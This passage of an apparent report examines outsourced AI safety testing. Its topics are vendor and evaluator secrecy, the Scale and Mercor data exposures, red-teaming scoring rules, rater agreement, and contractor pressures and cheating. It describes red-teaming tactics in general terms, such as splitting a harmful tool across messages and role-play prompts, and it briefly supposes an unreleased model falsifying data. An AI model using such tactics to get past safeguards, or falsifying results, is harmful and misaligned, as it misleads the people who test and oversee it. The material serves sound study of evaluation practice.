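Vendors also watch their workers' screens, partly to check that people work the hours they claim and don't hand the task to another chatbot. Euronews' *Зачем Big Tech знать, над чем вы работаете?* (2026) ("Why does Big Tech need to know what you're working on?") covered accusations in October that Scale spies on the people who train AI for it. Bindley's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup* (2026) reported that contractors suing Mercor allege the company monitored their computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims.

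Whatever the courts decide, monitoring can also compromise the developer's secrecy. A screenshot taken to check that a contractor is working may show the unreleased model on her screen. The vendor then holds a copy of material the developer may have tried to keep on its own computers.

### Contractors who read users' chats

Some human rating uses real conversations, so contractors learn users' secrets as well as the developer's. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Smith (2025) relayed Business Insider's interviews with four people who reviewed chats with Meta's AI through Alignerr and Scale's Outlier platform. They said they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some users sent selfies and explicit photos. They also said that unredacted personal details were more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for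 other clients.

Meta replied that it limits what personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle it. It also said that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, as its public policies allow. Four contractors are too few to show how often this happens, but the practice is not unusual. Smith lists earlier reports of contractors listening to recordings from Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Xbox.

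Users' privacy is the strongest reason for a strict NDA, since the public gains nothing when a contractor repeats a stranger's confession. But an NDA restricts only what the contractor passes on, so to limit what she learns, the developer has to remove names and numbers from the chats before sharing them. A rater judging whether a chatbot responded safely to a suicidal user needs most of the conversation but rarely needs the user's phone number.

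### What evaluation organisations may publish

Gig workers seldom expect to publish anything about their work, but evaluation organisations depend on publishing for their reputation, so they negotiate with developers largely over who has the final say on what is published. OpenAI set out its position in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), which includes excerpts from its contracts.

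According to the statement, outside assessors sign NDAs, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check the facts. The company offers to pay all of them, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results.

The excerpts give OpenAI more control than this summary suggests. One defines confidential information to include the contract's terms, the assessor's own work product, and anything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, products or technology. Another lets the assessor use its work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must approve each publication in writing. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to answer and don't list acceptable reasons for refusal.

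The most consequential term is "Non-Public Models", which covers any version of a model that the public can't use on the day the assessor wants to publish, and that version's outputs. Assessors often test such versions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given assessors early versions of its model o3 as well as the final candidates for release. It named METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs among the groups it worked with.

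Suppose an assessor catches an early version of a model falsifying data, and OpenAI retrains the model before release. The faulty version never becomes public, so the assessor still needs permission to describe that version's behavior. Yet researchers could learn a lot from the case, because it would show that the fault existed and that a particular test caught it.

Another excerpt has looser terms. Secrecy ends after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. Researchers can publish results from the public version of a model without OpenAI's approval, and they can make disclosures that a law or court requires. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative and didn't say which organisations had signed which terms, so readers of an evaluation can't tell which terms applied to it.

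METR's practice shows that an evaluator can get access to a model without giving the developer approval over what it publishes. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. It added that this wasn't true of the other reports on its website. For the GPT-5 report, METR gave up some control over its text to learn more about the model, and its disclosure let readers judge that trade for themselves.

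OpenAI also reviewed Apollo's report on its o1 model and the assessment of GPT-5 by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) before they were published. The review has not removed everything unwelcome. OpenAI's system card for Astra, for instance, includes Apollo's warning not to read much into the model's low rates of misbehaviour. But nobody outside OpenAI and the tester can tell how much the review removed from a published report.

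OpenAI has shown one way to make such decisions more visible. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A developer could explain cuts to an evaluator's report in the same way, for instance by stating that it had removed two paragraphs because they contained a working attack.

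A developer's power to choose who tests its models matters more than the money it pays them. An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result can still be reluctant to annoy the company that will commission its next test. Even METR, which refuses payment, depends on developers for access.

Evaluators have secrets to keep from developers too. A developer that obtains a test's questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then no longer measures what it should. OpenAI says it offers some assessors "zero-data retention", meaning it doesn't store what they type or what the model replies. Without such an arrangement, a group like SecureBio could spend months writing virology questions that lose much of their value after an afternoon of testing.

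### Open files and a new owner at Scale AI

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale had been running confidential projects for Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in Google Docs files that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the journalists read thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects.

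The workers lost privacy as well. Awesome Capital reports that other open spreadsheets listed the names and private email addresses of thousands of workers. One, titled "Good and Bad Folks", labelled dozens of them "high quality" or "cheating". Other documents showed individual contractors' pay and disputes over it.

We can be more confident about this exposure than about most leaks because journalists read the files themselves. We don't know whether a rival or a criminal also read them. Outsiders could edit some of the files, which could have been worse than a leak. An outsider who changed a line in a rating manual might have changed how hundreds of people judged a model, and the developer might have blamed the odd results on careless workers.

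Contractors told Business Insider the system was "incredibly janky". Open links were probably convenient, since a vendor whose workforce changes from week to week would otherwise have to give each new worker access to every file and later revoke it.

In the same month, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Meta's rivals had to decide whether to trust a supplier it partly owned. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, a note from an investment research firm, says that developers give vendors like Scale safety data, scoring guides for evaluations, outputs from unreleased models and plans for future ones. According to Sacra, Google had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back. OpenAI was leaving too, although it told Bloomberg it had been reducing its work with Scale for months before the deal.

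Nobody has shown that Meta saw a rival's files. Scale's confidentiality agreements presumably still applied after the sale, but Google wanted to leave Scale anyway. A client can sue under such an agreement after a leak, but by then the rival has the information.

A similar argument broke out in 2026 over vendors' Chinese clients. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants more Chinese developers as clients. The founders of two competitors, Scale and Micro1, criticised Mercor for such sales, as Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("Billionaires of the AI market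 fall out over Mercor"). Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping Chinese clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

On 5 December 2026 Scale restated its policy of not selling data to Chinese developers. Writing for the company in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) argues that data for training and testing models reveals the priorities of the developers who commissioned it. Scale sells to the American military and competes with Mercor, so it profits if clients agree. The argument is still plausible for safety testing. A rival or hostile government that saw a vendor's order for 5,000 prompts about nerve agents would learn which weakness worried the client.

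### The Mercor breach

The largest known failure of secrecy at a data vendor started with LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys from computers where it was installed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes. Mercor was among the companies that installed one.

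Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, later claimed to have Mercor's data, offered it for sale and published samples. The samples appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Mercor published its findings on 25 June, in a public update (2026) and in a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that it sent to the people affected. These leave a wide gap between what the company has admitted and what others claim:

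| | What Mercor has confirmed | What hackers, plaintiffs or unnamed sources claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Someone had access from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data | Lapsus$ says that it has the data |
| Amount | No total | About four terabytes |
| People affected | "Only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 |
| Workers' data | Personal information, with the details in each person's notice | Social Security numbers, interview videos, identity documents, face scans and screenshots |
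| Clients' data | A "very limited" impact | Datasets and details of secret projects |

The figure of four terabytes comes from the hackers. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* repeats their breakdown: 939 gigabytes of Mercor's source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and three terabytes of files said to include video interviews and identity documents. These add up to 4.15 terabytes, which is consistent with the hackers' total, but extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

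The lawsuit's figure of 40,000 people affected could be consistent with Mercor's description of a very limited subset, since it would be 0.8% of five million. Neither number is an official count, and the copy of the notice that Massachusetts published omits the types of data taken.

The clients' losses matter most for AI development but are the least clear. Mercor said the damage was limited because many customers use their own platforms instead of Mercor's. It also said it had given each customer its own findings, but it hasn't made them public. The Next Web, relying partly on Wired, reported that the breach might have revealed how several developers choose and label their training data.

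There is no public evidence that the intruders obtained red-teaming results. But a vendor that does both kinds of work might well store the results of both in the same places. TechInformed found that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools for its projects. A contractor who finds a serious weakness would naturally describe it in one of them.

The clients reacted differently. A Meta spokesman confirmed to Bindley that the company had stopped work with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Anthropic declined to comment to Bindley.

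Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. But Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta had ended its relationship with Mercor, so the statement can be true only if Mercor no longer counted Meta among those labs.

The breach did little visible harm to Mercor's sales. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, as 茄子 reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026) ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), citing The Information. Developers seem to have found it easier to accept the risk than to replace the workforce.

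Contractors had less choice, and many went to court. Bindley counted at least seven proposed class actions within weeks. One, filed on 1 April, accuses Mercor of failing to protect its systems and of relying on LiteLLM without monitoring it closely enough. Other plaintiffs object to what the company collected, alleging that it used recordings of job interviews to train AI and broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners. Mercor calls the claims speculative. A court could find that Mercor collected too much data even if it did nothing wrong in installing LiteLLM. Collecting less, for example by not taking face scans, would have left less for hackers to steal.

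### Does outsourcing silence workers and spread secrets?

Critics of outsourcing can use these cases to argue that it both stops the people who know most about a model from speaking and gives more companies the chance to leak information.

Some outsourced workers have talked to reporters in spite of their contracts. Sama's labellers spoke to Perrigo, and contractors for Scale and Meta spoke to Business Insider. Employees also face limits on what they can say. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

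Contractors face a pressure that employees don't, because a vendor can stop offering them tasks without dismissing them or giving a reason. They may also not know which developer to warn. Journalists tend to hear about low pay and disturbing material, and a contractor who notices an odd pattern in a model's replies is unlikely to call a newspaper. Nobody appears to have compared how often employees and contractors report such patterns, so the number of reports lost to outsourcing is a guess.

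Sharing secrets with more companies raises the risk of a leak. Suppose that any company holding a developer's secrets has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that breaches are independent. A developer that shares nothing faces a 5% risk. If it shares its secrets with five vendors, the chance that at least one of the six companies is breached is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The 5% is invented, but the risk would rise steeply from any small starting figure. Vendors also hold the secrets of rival developers, so one breach can expose several developers at once.

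However, the calculation treats every breach as equally bad, although a breach at a vendor that stores little data exposes little. The breaches also aren't independent. Mercor told Nolan that it was one of thousands of companies hit through LiteLLM, and a developer that installed the same software would have been exposed even without hiring a vendor. Work kept in-house can leak too. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta caused an internal leak by recording its employees' computers to collect training data.

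Developers have a strong case for strict terms when outside testers handle dangerous models, including control over where the models run and who can log in. Evaluators in biology and hacking sometimes get versions that answer any request, because they need to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Mistakes with such models can affect people outside the test. OpenAI disclosed that a setup error had let models reach the internet during hacking exercises run by Irregular, which were supposed to be offline. In August 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three developers involved a single outside tester.

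That is an argument for tight security, which is different from requiring testers to keep quiet. Scale left its files open, Mercor installed poisoned software, and Irregular misconfigured a test. None of these failures happened because a tester broke a promise, so stricter NDAs would not have prevented them. The developers could have reduced the damage by keeping files and models on their own systems, giving each tester access only to what the task required, and deleting whatever remained when the work ended.

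Looser rules on speech would do developers little harm by comparison. A gig worker's contract could protect prompts, models and users' data but leave her free to discuss her pay and hours. It could also give her a way to contact the developer without revealing the developer's name. An evaluation organisation's contract could give the developer 30 days to ask for the removal of working attacks and genuine trade secrets. After that, the evaluator could publish and state how much it had removed.

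## Writing the instructions and checking the work

What testers find depends largely on their instructions, which usually include a list of harms, a rule for scoring them, and a quota or time limit. A reviewer then accepts or rejects their work.

A finding can get lost at any of these points. Suppose the developer of a health chatbot lists wrong doses among the harms but not flattery. A doctor who sees the chatbot congratulate a patient for skipping insulin then has nowhere to record it. If the scoring rule counts only doses that could kill, a dose that would put someone in hospital passes as safe. Testers with ten minutes per conversation never reach the fortieth message, by which time the chatbot may have lost track of the patient's allergies. And if reviewers reject reports that fit no category, testers who earn money only for accepted work will stop sending them.

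### Scale AI's rules for cyber testing

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, explain how Scale AI writes instructions for red teaming that checks whether a model would help someone break into a computer system. Scale settles two things in writing before testing starts.

The list of attacks that prompt writers work from limits what they test. Scale's list covers eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, and its staff or contractors wrote 1,849 prompts to match. If they spread the prompts evenly, each of the 160 combinations got about a dozen. A capability missing from the list would get no prompts, however dangerous it was.

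Who draws up the list therefore matters. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that US government experts advised on the scope and question categories of DualChem, a Scale test of whether models give dangerous help with chemistry. Such experts may know of threats that a vendor doesn't, but they may be less interested in ordinary cases, such as a teenager asking which cleaning products to mix.

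Scale also decides in advance how to score a conversation. Graders decide what the user was asking for before they read the model's reply, because the same request would look innocent next to a harmless reply and malicious next to a dangerous one. They then judge how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. A working program brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the program and only has to find a target.

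The two judgements together decide whether a finding is medium, high or critical. For example, if a model writes a working program that scans software for weaknesses, Scale rates the finding medium when the user wanted to check their own code. The same program is a critical finding when the user named somebody else's system as the target, because the model had a clear warning and helped anyway. The score therefore reflects how well the model judged the user as well as how dangerous its output was.

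Graders score the conversation as a whole, so a model still fails if it hands over a harmful tool in three harmless-looking pieces. They also ignore cover stories and judge the request itself. A model that refuses a legitimate request fails too, since most people who ask for help with computer security are defending something. To test for this, Scale writes four versions of the same topic and checks that the model gets more cautious as the risk rises.

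The rule's weakness is that careful criminals don't name their targets. A criminal who asks for a scanner "for my own website" gets the same program, but the grader records a medium finding. In *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the security firm Irregular, graders instead assume that the user means to attack, estimate the harm that could follow, and separately estimate how much the reply would help a defender. Scale's rule seems better for deciding which of a model's mistakes to fix first, while Irregular's approach seems better for estimating the worst harm that could come of a reply.

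Scale's published results come from a simpler test than the one its staff describe. In September 2026, the company ran its prompts against six models, and an AI judge counted a violation whenever a reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, a model that anyone can download, had violations on 44% of prompts. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. But each prompt was a single message, so the test couldn't catch a task split across several messages. The percentages also don't separate medium findings from critical ones.

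### How the scoring rule changes the result

Changing the scoring rule can greatly change the result, even when the model's replies stay the same. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then used eight automated methods from those papers to score 1,040 replies that two older Llama models had given under attack. The models' failure rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the method.

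One of the methods gave each reply a score from 1 to 5. The models failed 4.6% of the time when the researchers counted every score of 3 or more as a failure, but only 1.3% when they counted just the 5s, as some papers do. Two other methods rated different models as safer, although a human who read all the replies found little difference between the models.

The overall rates don't show how concentrated the disagreement was. All eight methods agreed that 918 of the replies were harmless, but they disagreed about 39 of the 48 replies that the human judged harmful. In one disputed reply, a model asked to write fake news had produced an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Some methods counted it as violent and others as parody. Wan and colleagues relied on a single human judge, who admitted being unable to check some claims about unfamiliar countries, so the 48 are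 one person's judgment and can't be treated as the correct answer. Still, a developer that reports a failure rate of 2% has told readers very little unless it also gives the rule it used to decide what counts as a failure.

### Anthropic's crowd study of 2022

Developers can also leave the list of harms almost blank. Anthropic did so in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the study that Gillespie and colleagues used as their main example of outsourced red teaming. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through the gig platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. The models tested are long out of date, but few developers have since described their instructions and payments as fully.

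The researchers asked workers to make a chatbot "behave badly" and suggested a few topics, but didn't define harm. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they made at least $15 an hour.

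The workers produced 38,961 attacks and, by their own ratings, succeeded about 35% of the time. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, or more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful replies, but the paper doesn't report what share of the successes came from the busiest workers. Anthropic found that correcting for the busiest and the most skilled workers didn't significantly change its main results, though such corrections can't add the ideas that a more evenly balanced crowd might have had.

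The pay encouraged volume. At $8.50 a set, someone who sped up from two sets an hour to four would earn $34 an hour instead of $17. Some workers used a template that asked for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for a given group, and changed the letter and the group each time. The developer learns about as much from the first three such attacks as from a hundred, though all hundred count toward the total.

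None of the workers asked the models to write malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. The crowd's data also had no examples of asking a model to play a nasty character, which Anthropic's own staff found in informal tests would make it say offensive things. The researchers had left code out of the instructions to encourage creativity. They wondered whether they should have mentioned it, and said they didn't know how to balance creativity with more specific instructions.

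The study's best-known result also depends on how one scores the attacks. Anthropic reported that the models it had trained with human feedback became harder to provoke as they got larger. This trend appears in scores from a program trained on the workers' choices to recognise harmful replies, but not in the workers' own ratings of their success. Anthropic expected those models to score well with the program because it had trained them to do so.

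### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Anthropic then checked the workers' judgement by having three reviewers, all hired through Upwork, rate the success of each attack in a sample of 1,000. Unlike the Sama labeller whose question went unanswered, these reviewers could ask Anthropic's researchers about difficult cases on Slack.

To measure how far raters agree, researchers often use a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by luck. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each read the same 100 replies and each call ten of them harmful:

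| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: harmful** | 4 | 6 |
| **Ana: harmless** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 replies out of 100, which sounds good. But if both had picked their ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because most replies are harmless and both reviewers usually say so. (The chance that both say "harmful" is 0.1 × 0.1, the chance that both say "harmless" is 0.9 × 0.9, and together these make 0.82.) Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond luck by the most they could have achieved:

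κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ana and Ben agree on only four of the 16 replies that at least one of them called harmful, which are the replies a safety test is meant to find. If each had called half the replies harmful, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic measured agreement with a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa between the original worker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 4. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. They call this agreement poor to fair.

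Low agreement can mean that the raters were careless, that the instructions were vague, or that reasonable people disagree about what is harmful. Kappa doesn't show which. Some workers had asked the model for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and a reviewer who didn't know chemistry would have had to guess whether the answers were any good. A developer has to read the disputed conversations to find out why the raters disagreed.

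### Working against the clock

Time limits are another part of the instructions. The Hitachi subsidiary GlobalLogic employs people to rate replies from Google's chatbot, Gemini. Ten of its current and former workers spoke to The Guardian for Bansal's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025). One had 30 minutes for each task when she started, but about six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, in which she had no expertise.

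Raters used to be able to skip tasks they didn't fully understand. In December 2024 Google told its contractors to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. That could work if somebody reads the notes. But if an analyst only averages the scores, a clearly written reply that names the wrong drug can still score well.

The rules on harm changed too. In April 2025 GlobalLogic told raters that a model which repeated a user's slurs or violent material had not committed a safety violation, as long as the model hadn't come up with the material itself. Google told Bansal that its policy on hate speech hadn't changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception for content whose public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. There are good arguments for the new rule for raters, since a historian may want a model to quote a racist pamphlet. But it means that scores from before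 and after the change aren't comparable. A model that repeated users' slurs in ten conversations out of 1,000 would go from ten violations to none without behaving any better.

When two raters disagreed, GlobalLogic had them meet to settle the difference. One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. The final figures would then show high agreement, and the developer wouldn't know anybody had objected. Google said the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models.

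Gig workers can lose pay when a task exceeds its time limit. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Scale's Outlier platform and its competitors. On some Outlier projects, workers who exceeded the limit could continue at a lower rate, but received nothing if they ran out of extra time too. One teacher with a doctorate spent two hours on a document in which the system had flagged two errors, could find only one, and faced earning nothing. Under the same rule, a red-teamer still working out a strange failure would be better off financially dropping it and submitting an obvious one.

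### "They want the blue team to win"

A tester's boss can influence the work more than the written instructions do. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Most were employees of technology companies or university researchers, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Two worked for firms that test other companies' systems, and both described pressure to go easy on the blue team, the engineers who defend the system.

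One tester said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that letting the blue team win would save a lot of trouble later. He also described a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. The other tester said his team had found a way to interrupt the sensors that supplied data to weather-forecasting software. Managers at first thought some of the team's fake disaster warnings might make good publicity, but then they got angry and ordered the testers to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he told the researchers. He said the blue team had no way to fix the flaw.

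Two people's recollections can't show how common this is among outsourcing firms, and the researchers didn't interview the managers. An employee at another company also described being at odds with the product director. But an outsourced team has an extra reason to give way, because the client that wants good news also decides whether to hire the firm again. Eleven interviewees said testing began only after the software had been built, when a serious flaw is expensive to fix.

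Others worked from lists of forbidden words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received between 4,000 and 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four employees divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed nothing else. Testing against such a list is easy to audit, since anyone can check whether a word appears, but it misses dangerous rumours spread in ordinary words and fails chatbots that quote a forbidden word to explain it.

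The expert on the government chatbot was also told by his manager to use his imagination and ignore methods already described online, because the engineers would have protected against those. If they hadn't, the testing wouldn't reveal it. Ren and colleagues think that regulation encourages this kind of minimal testing. An engineer at an online retailer told them that the company didn't want to be the least compliant in its industry, but was aiming for second least.

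### Hired hands and clients' categories

Researchers noticed decades ago that people who do routine work on someone else's study tend to cut corners. In 1966 the American sociologist Julius Roth published "Hired Hand Research", an essay about the assistants who conduct interviews and classify data for social scientists. Roth defined a hired hand as someone with no stake in the research, who expects only to do what the job requires and hand in results that will "pass inspection". Interviewers asked fewer follow-up questions than they should have, and observers wrote down less. Roth compared them to factory workers who quietly agree to limit their output. He thought cutting corners was an inevitable result of how the work was organised, not a moral failing.

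In one of Roth's examples, a team classified interactions between patients from transcripts. They could enter a question mark when they couldn't hear something, and they did so more often as the months went by. Every two months the project checked how closely the coders agreed. The coders thought the categories made little sense, so on checking days they conspired to reach an agreement score of 0.70, which was enough to keep the study going.

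Modern projects can produce high agreement scores without any collusion. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) asked crowdworkers how long everyday activities last, scored each worker's competence, and removed unreliable answers until agreement reached 0.6 on a scale like kappa's. This filters out people who aren't paying attention, but on a question about harm it could also filter out the only person who recognised an insult.

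Roth's essay explains why people do less than their instructions require. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, has studied the opposite problem, workers following instructions they have reason to doubt. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), by Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork at companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia that label images for AI developers. The researchers found that clients' interests and priorities shaped the labels, because clients chose the categories and workers came to treat those categories as a technical matter. Many people instead blame biased labels on the prejudices of whoever applied them.

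*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) examined three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina, using 210 sets of instructions and 55 interviews. It concluded that insecure work and dependence on the income made workers obedient. A worker who risks losing pay over a label will try to guess what the client wants. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting such work, cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that a client rejected or didn't pay for. Unclear instructions often caused the rejections. Employees may also hesitate to complain. In September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about differences in pay, AFP reported, though staff cuts had been under way since the start of the year.

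None of this research is about safety testing, and Anthropic's study only partly fits it. The workers in the study told the company that they enjoyed the job and wanted to make AI less harmful, yet some still used templates. Being paid per set may have mattered more than whether they cared. The two explanations also call for different remedies. A developer can pay by the hour and check the work if testers are cutting corners. But if they are obediently applying a bad category, checking their work against it will only confirm that they applied it.

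### Chatbots, sabotage and rented accounts

Some workers have a chatbot do the job, like the retail specialist who asked Copilot how to defeat it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two of them said contractors had been fired for using AI, and one of the three shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts forbid the use of AI and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using it.

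How many people do this is uncertain. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used AI to produce text, and a later survey in which 34% of workers on the platform Prolific admitted using it for open-ended questions. These figures are for writing tasks in general, of which prompt writing is one kind.

The reviewers who look for AI use on OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because the people who wrote their instructions consider it unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They must also keep their reasons from the person they suspect, so that cheats don't learn what to hide. As a result, a contractor who naturally writes formally, perhaps in a second language, can lose the job without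 learning what the evidence was.

Using a chatbot isn't always cheating. One of the outsourced testers in China used ChatGPT to produce variations on his test material and proposed the method to his team, and everyone adopted it. The client can then know where the material came from and allow for it. But if testers hide their chatbot use, the developer might think it has, say, 5,000 attacks from 200 people when many of them are one chatbot's ideas. If the model resists those attacks, the developer will overestimate how well it would resist a person.

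Deliberate sabotage is harder to measure. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. That may be right for ratings, where several people can judge the same reply. But if a red-teamer finds a serious flaw and doesn't report it, there is no record for anyone to compare with other results.

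A developer may also be wrong about who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in Outlier accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Outlier pays people in rich countries more for the same work, so workers elsewhere buy or rent accounts from them and disguise their location. When AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Romanian account holder offering 40% of the earnings, six people from Kenya responded. One said the Canadian owner of another account gave him half. Another claimed to run a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

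The people making these claims were selling accounts. When the reporters tried to buy one for $70, the seller asked for another $30, then another $50, and never delivered the account. The investigation shows that the trade exists but not how many testers are impostors. Outlier said that it requires everyone to pass an identity check, uses software to look for signs of fraud, and closes suspicious accounts.

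Someone on a rented account may do excellent work, but a developer who wants to know which jokes people in Spain find cruel learns little from a rater in Nairobi. Renting can also create false agreement, because one person who controls three of the five accounts rating a reply can submit the same judgment three times.

### Which checks catch what

The damage depends on how people cheat. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 20 are harmful. One rater judges each reply, and careful raters make no mistakes. If one rater in ten isn't careful, the results look like this:

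| What one rater in ten does | Replies marked harmful | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rates carefully | 20 | 2.0% |
| Marks everything harmless | 18 | 1.8% |
| Clicks at random | about 68 | 6.8% |
| Gives the opposite of every right answer | 116 | 11.6% |

Random clicking and sabotage create many false alarms, which will annoy the developer and probably lead it to investigate. A rater who marks everything harmless misses every harmful reply in the batch, but changes the total so little that nobody would notice. That rater is also right 98% of the time, which would have met Facebook's old accuracy goal for moderators. Kappa is a better measure here because it would be zero for this rater, who agrees with a careful colleague no more often than chance would predict.

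Nobody appears to have compared the usual checks on real safety tests, so the next table is mostly inference.

| Problem | Effect on the result | Checks that help | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed raters who mark everything harmless | Harms go missing | Mixing in replies already known to be harmful | Harms unlike the known examples |
| Random or reversed ratings | False alarms, and blurred differences between models | Several raters for each reply | Occasional sabotage |
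| Templates and chatbot-written attacks | The model looks tougher than it is | Comparing prompts for similarity, watching people work | Text that someone has edited by hand |
| Rented accounts | Wrong country or expertise, false agreement | Repeated identity checks, live interviews | Owners who pass the check and hand over the account |
| Pressure to agree | False certainty | Keeping each rater's first answer | Errors that everyone shares |
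| Managers who want good news | Serious flaws disappear | A way for testers to contact the client | Testers who are afraid to use it |

Simple filters remove only the laziest work. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* accepted only people whose earlier clients had approved more than 95% of their work, and required them to spend at least five seconds on each task. A rater with that approval record could still mark everything harmless, as long as they waited five seconds each time. Stronger barriers don't guarantee good judgement either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 Americans classify texts from earlier studies on a website that blocked copying and pasting and screened for bots. They still agreed with the studies' human coders less often than AI models did.

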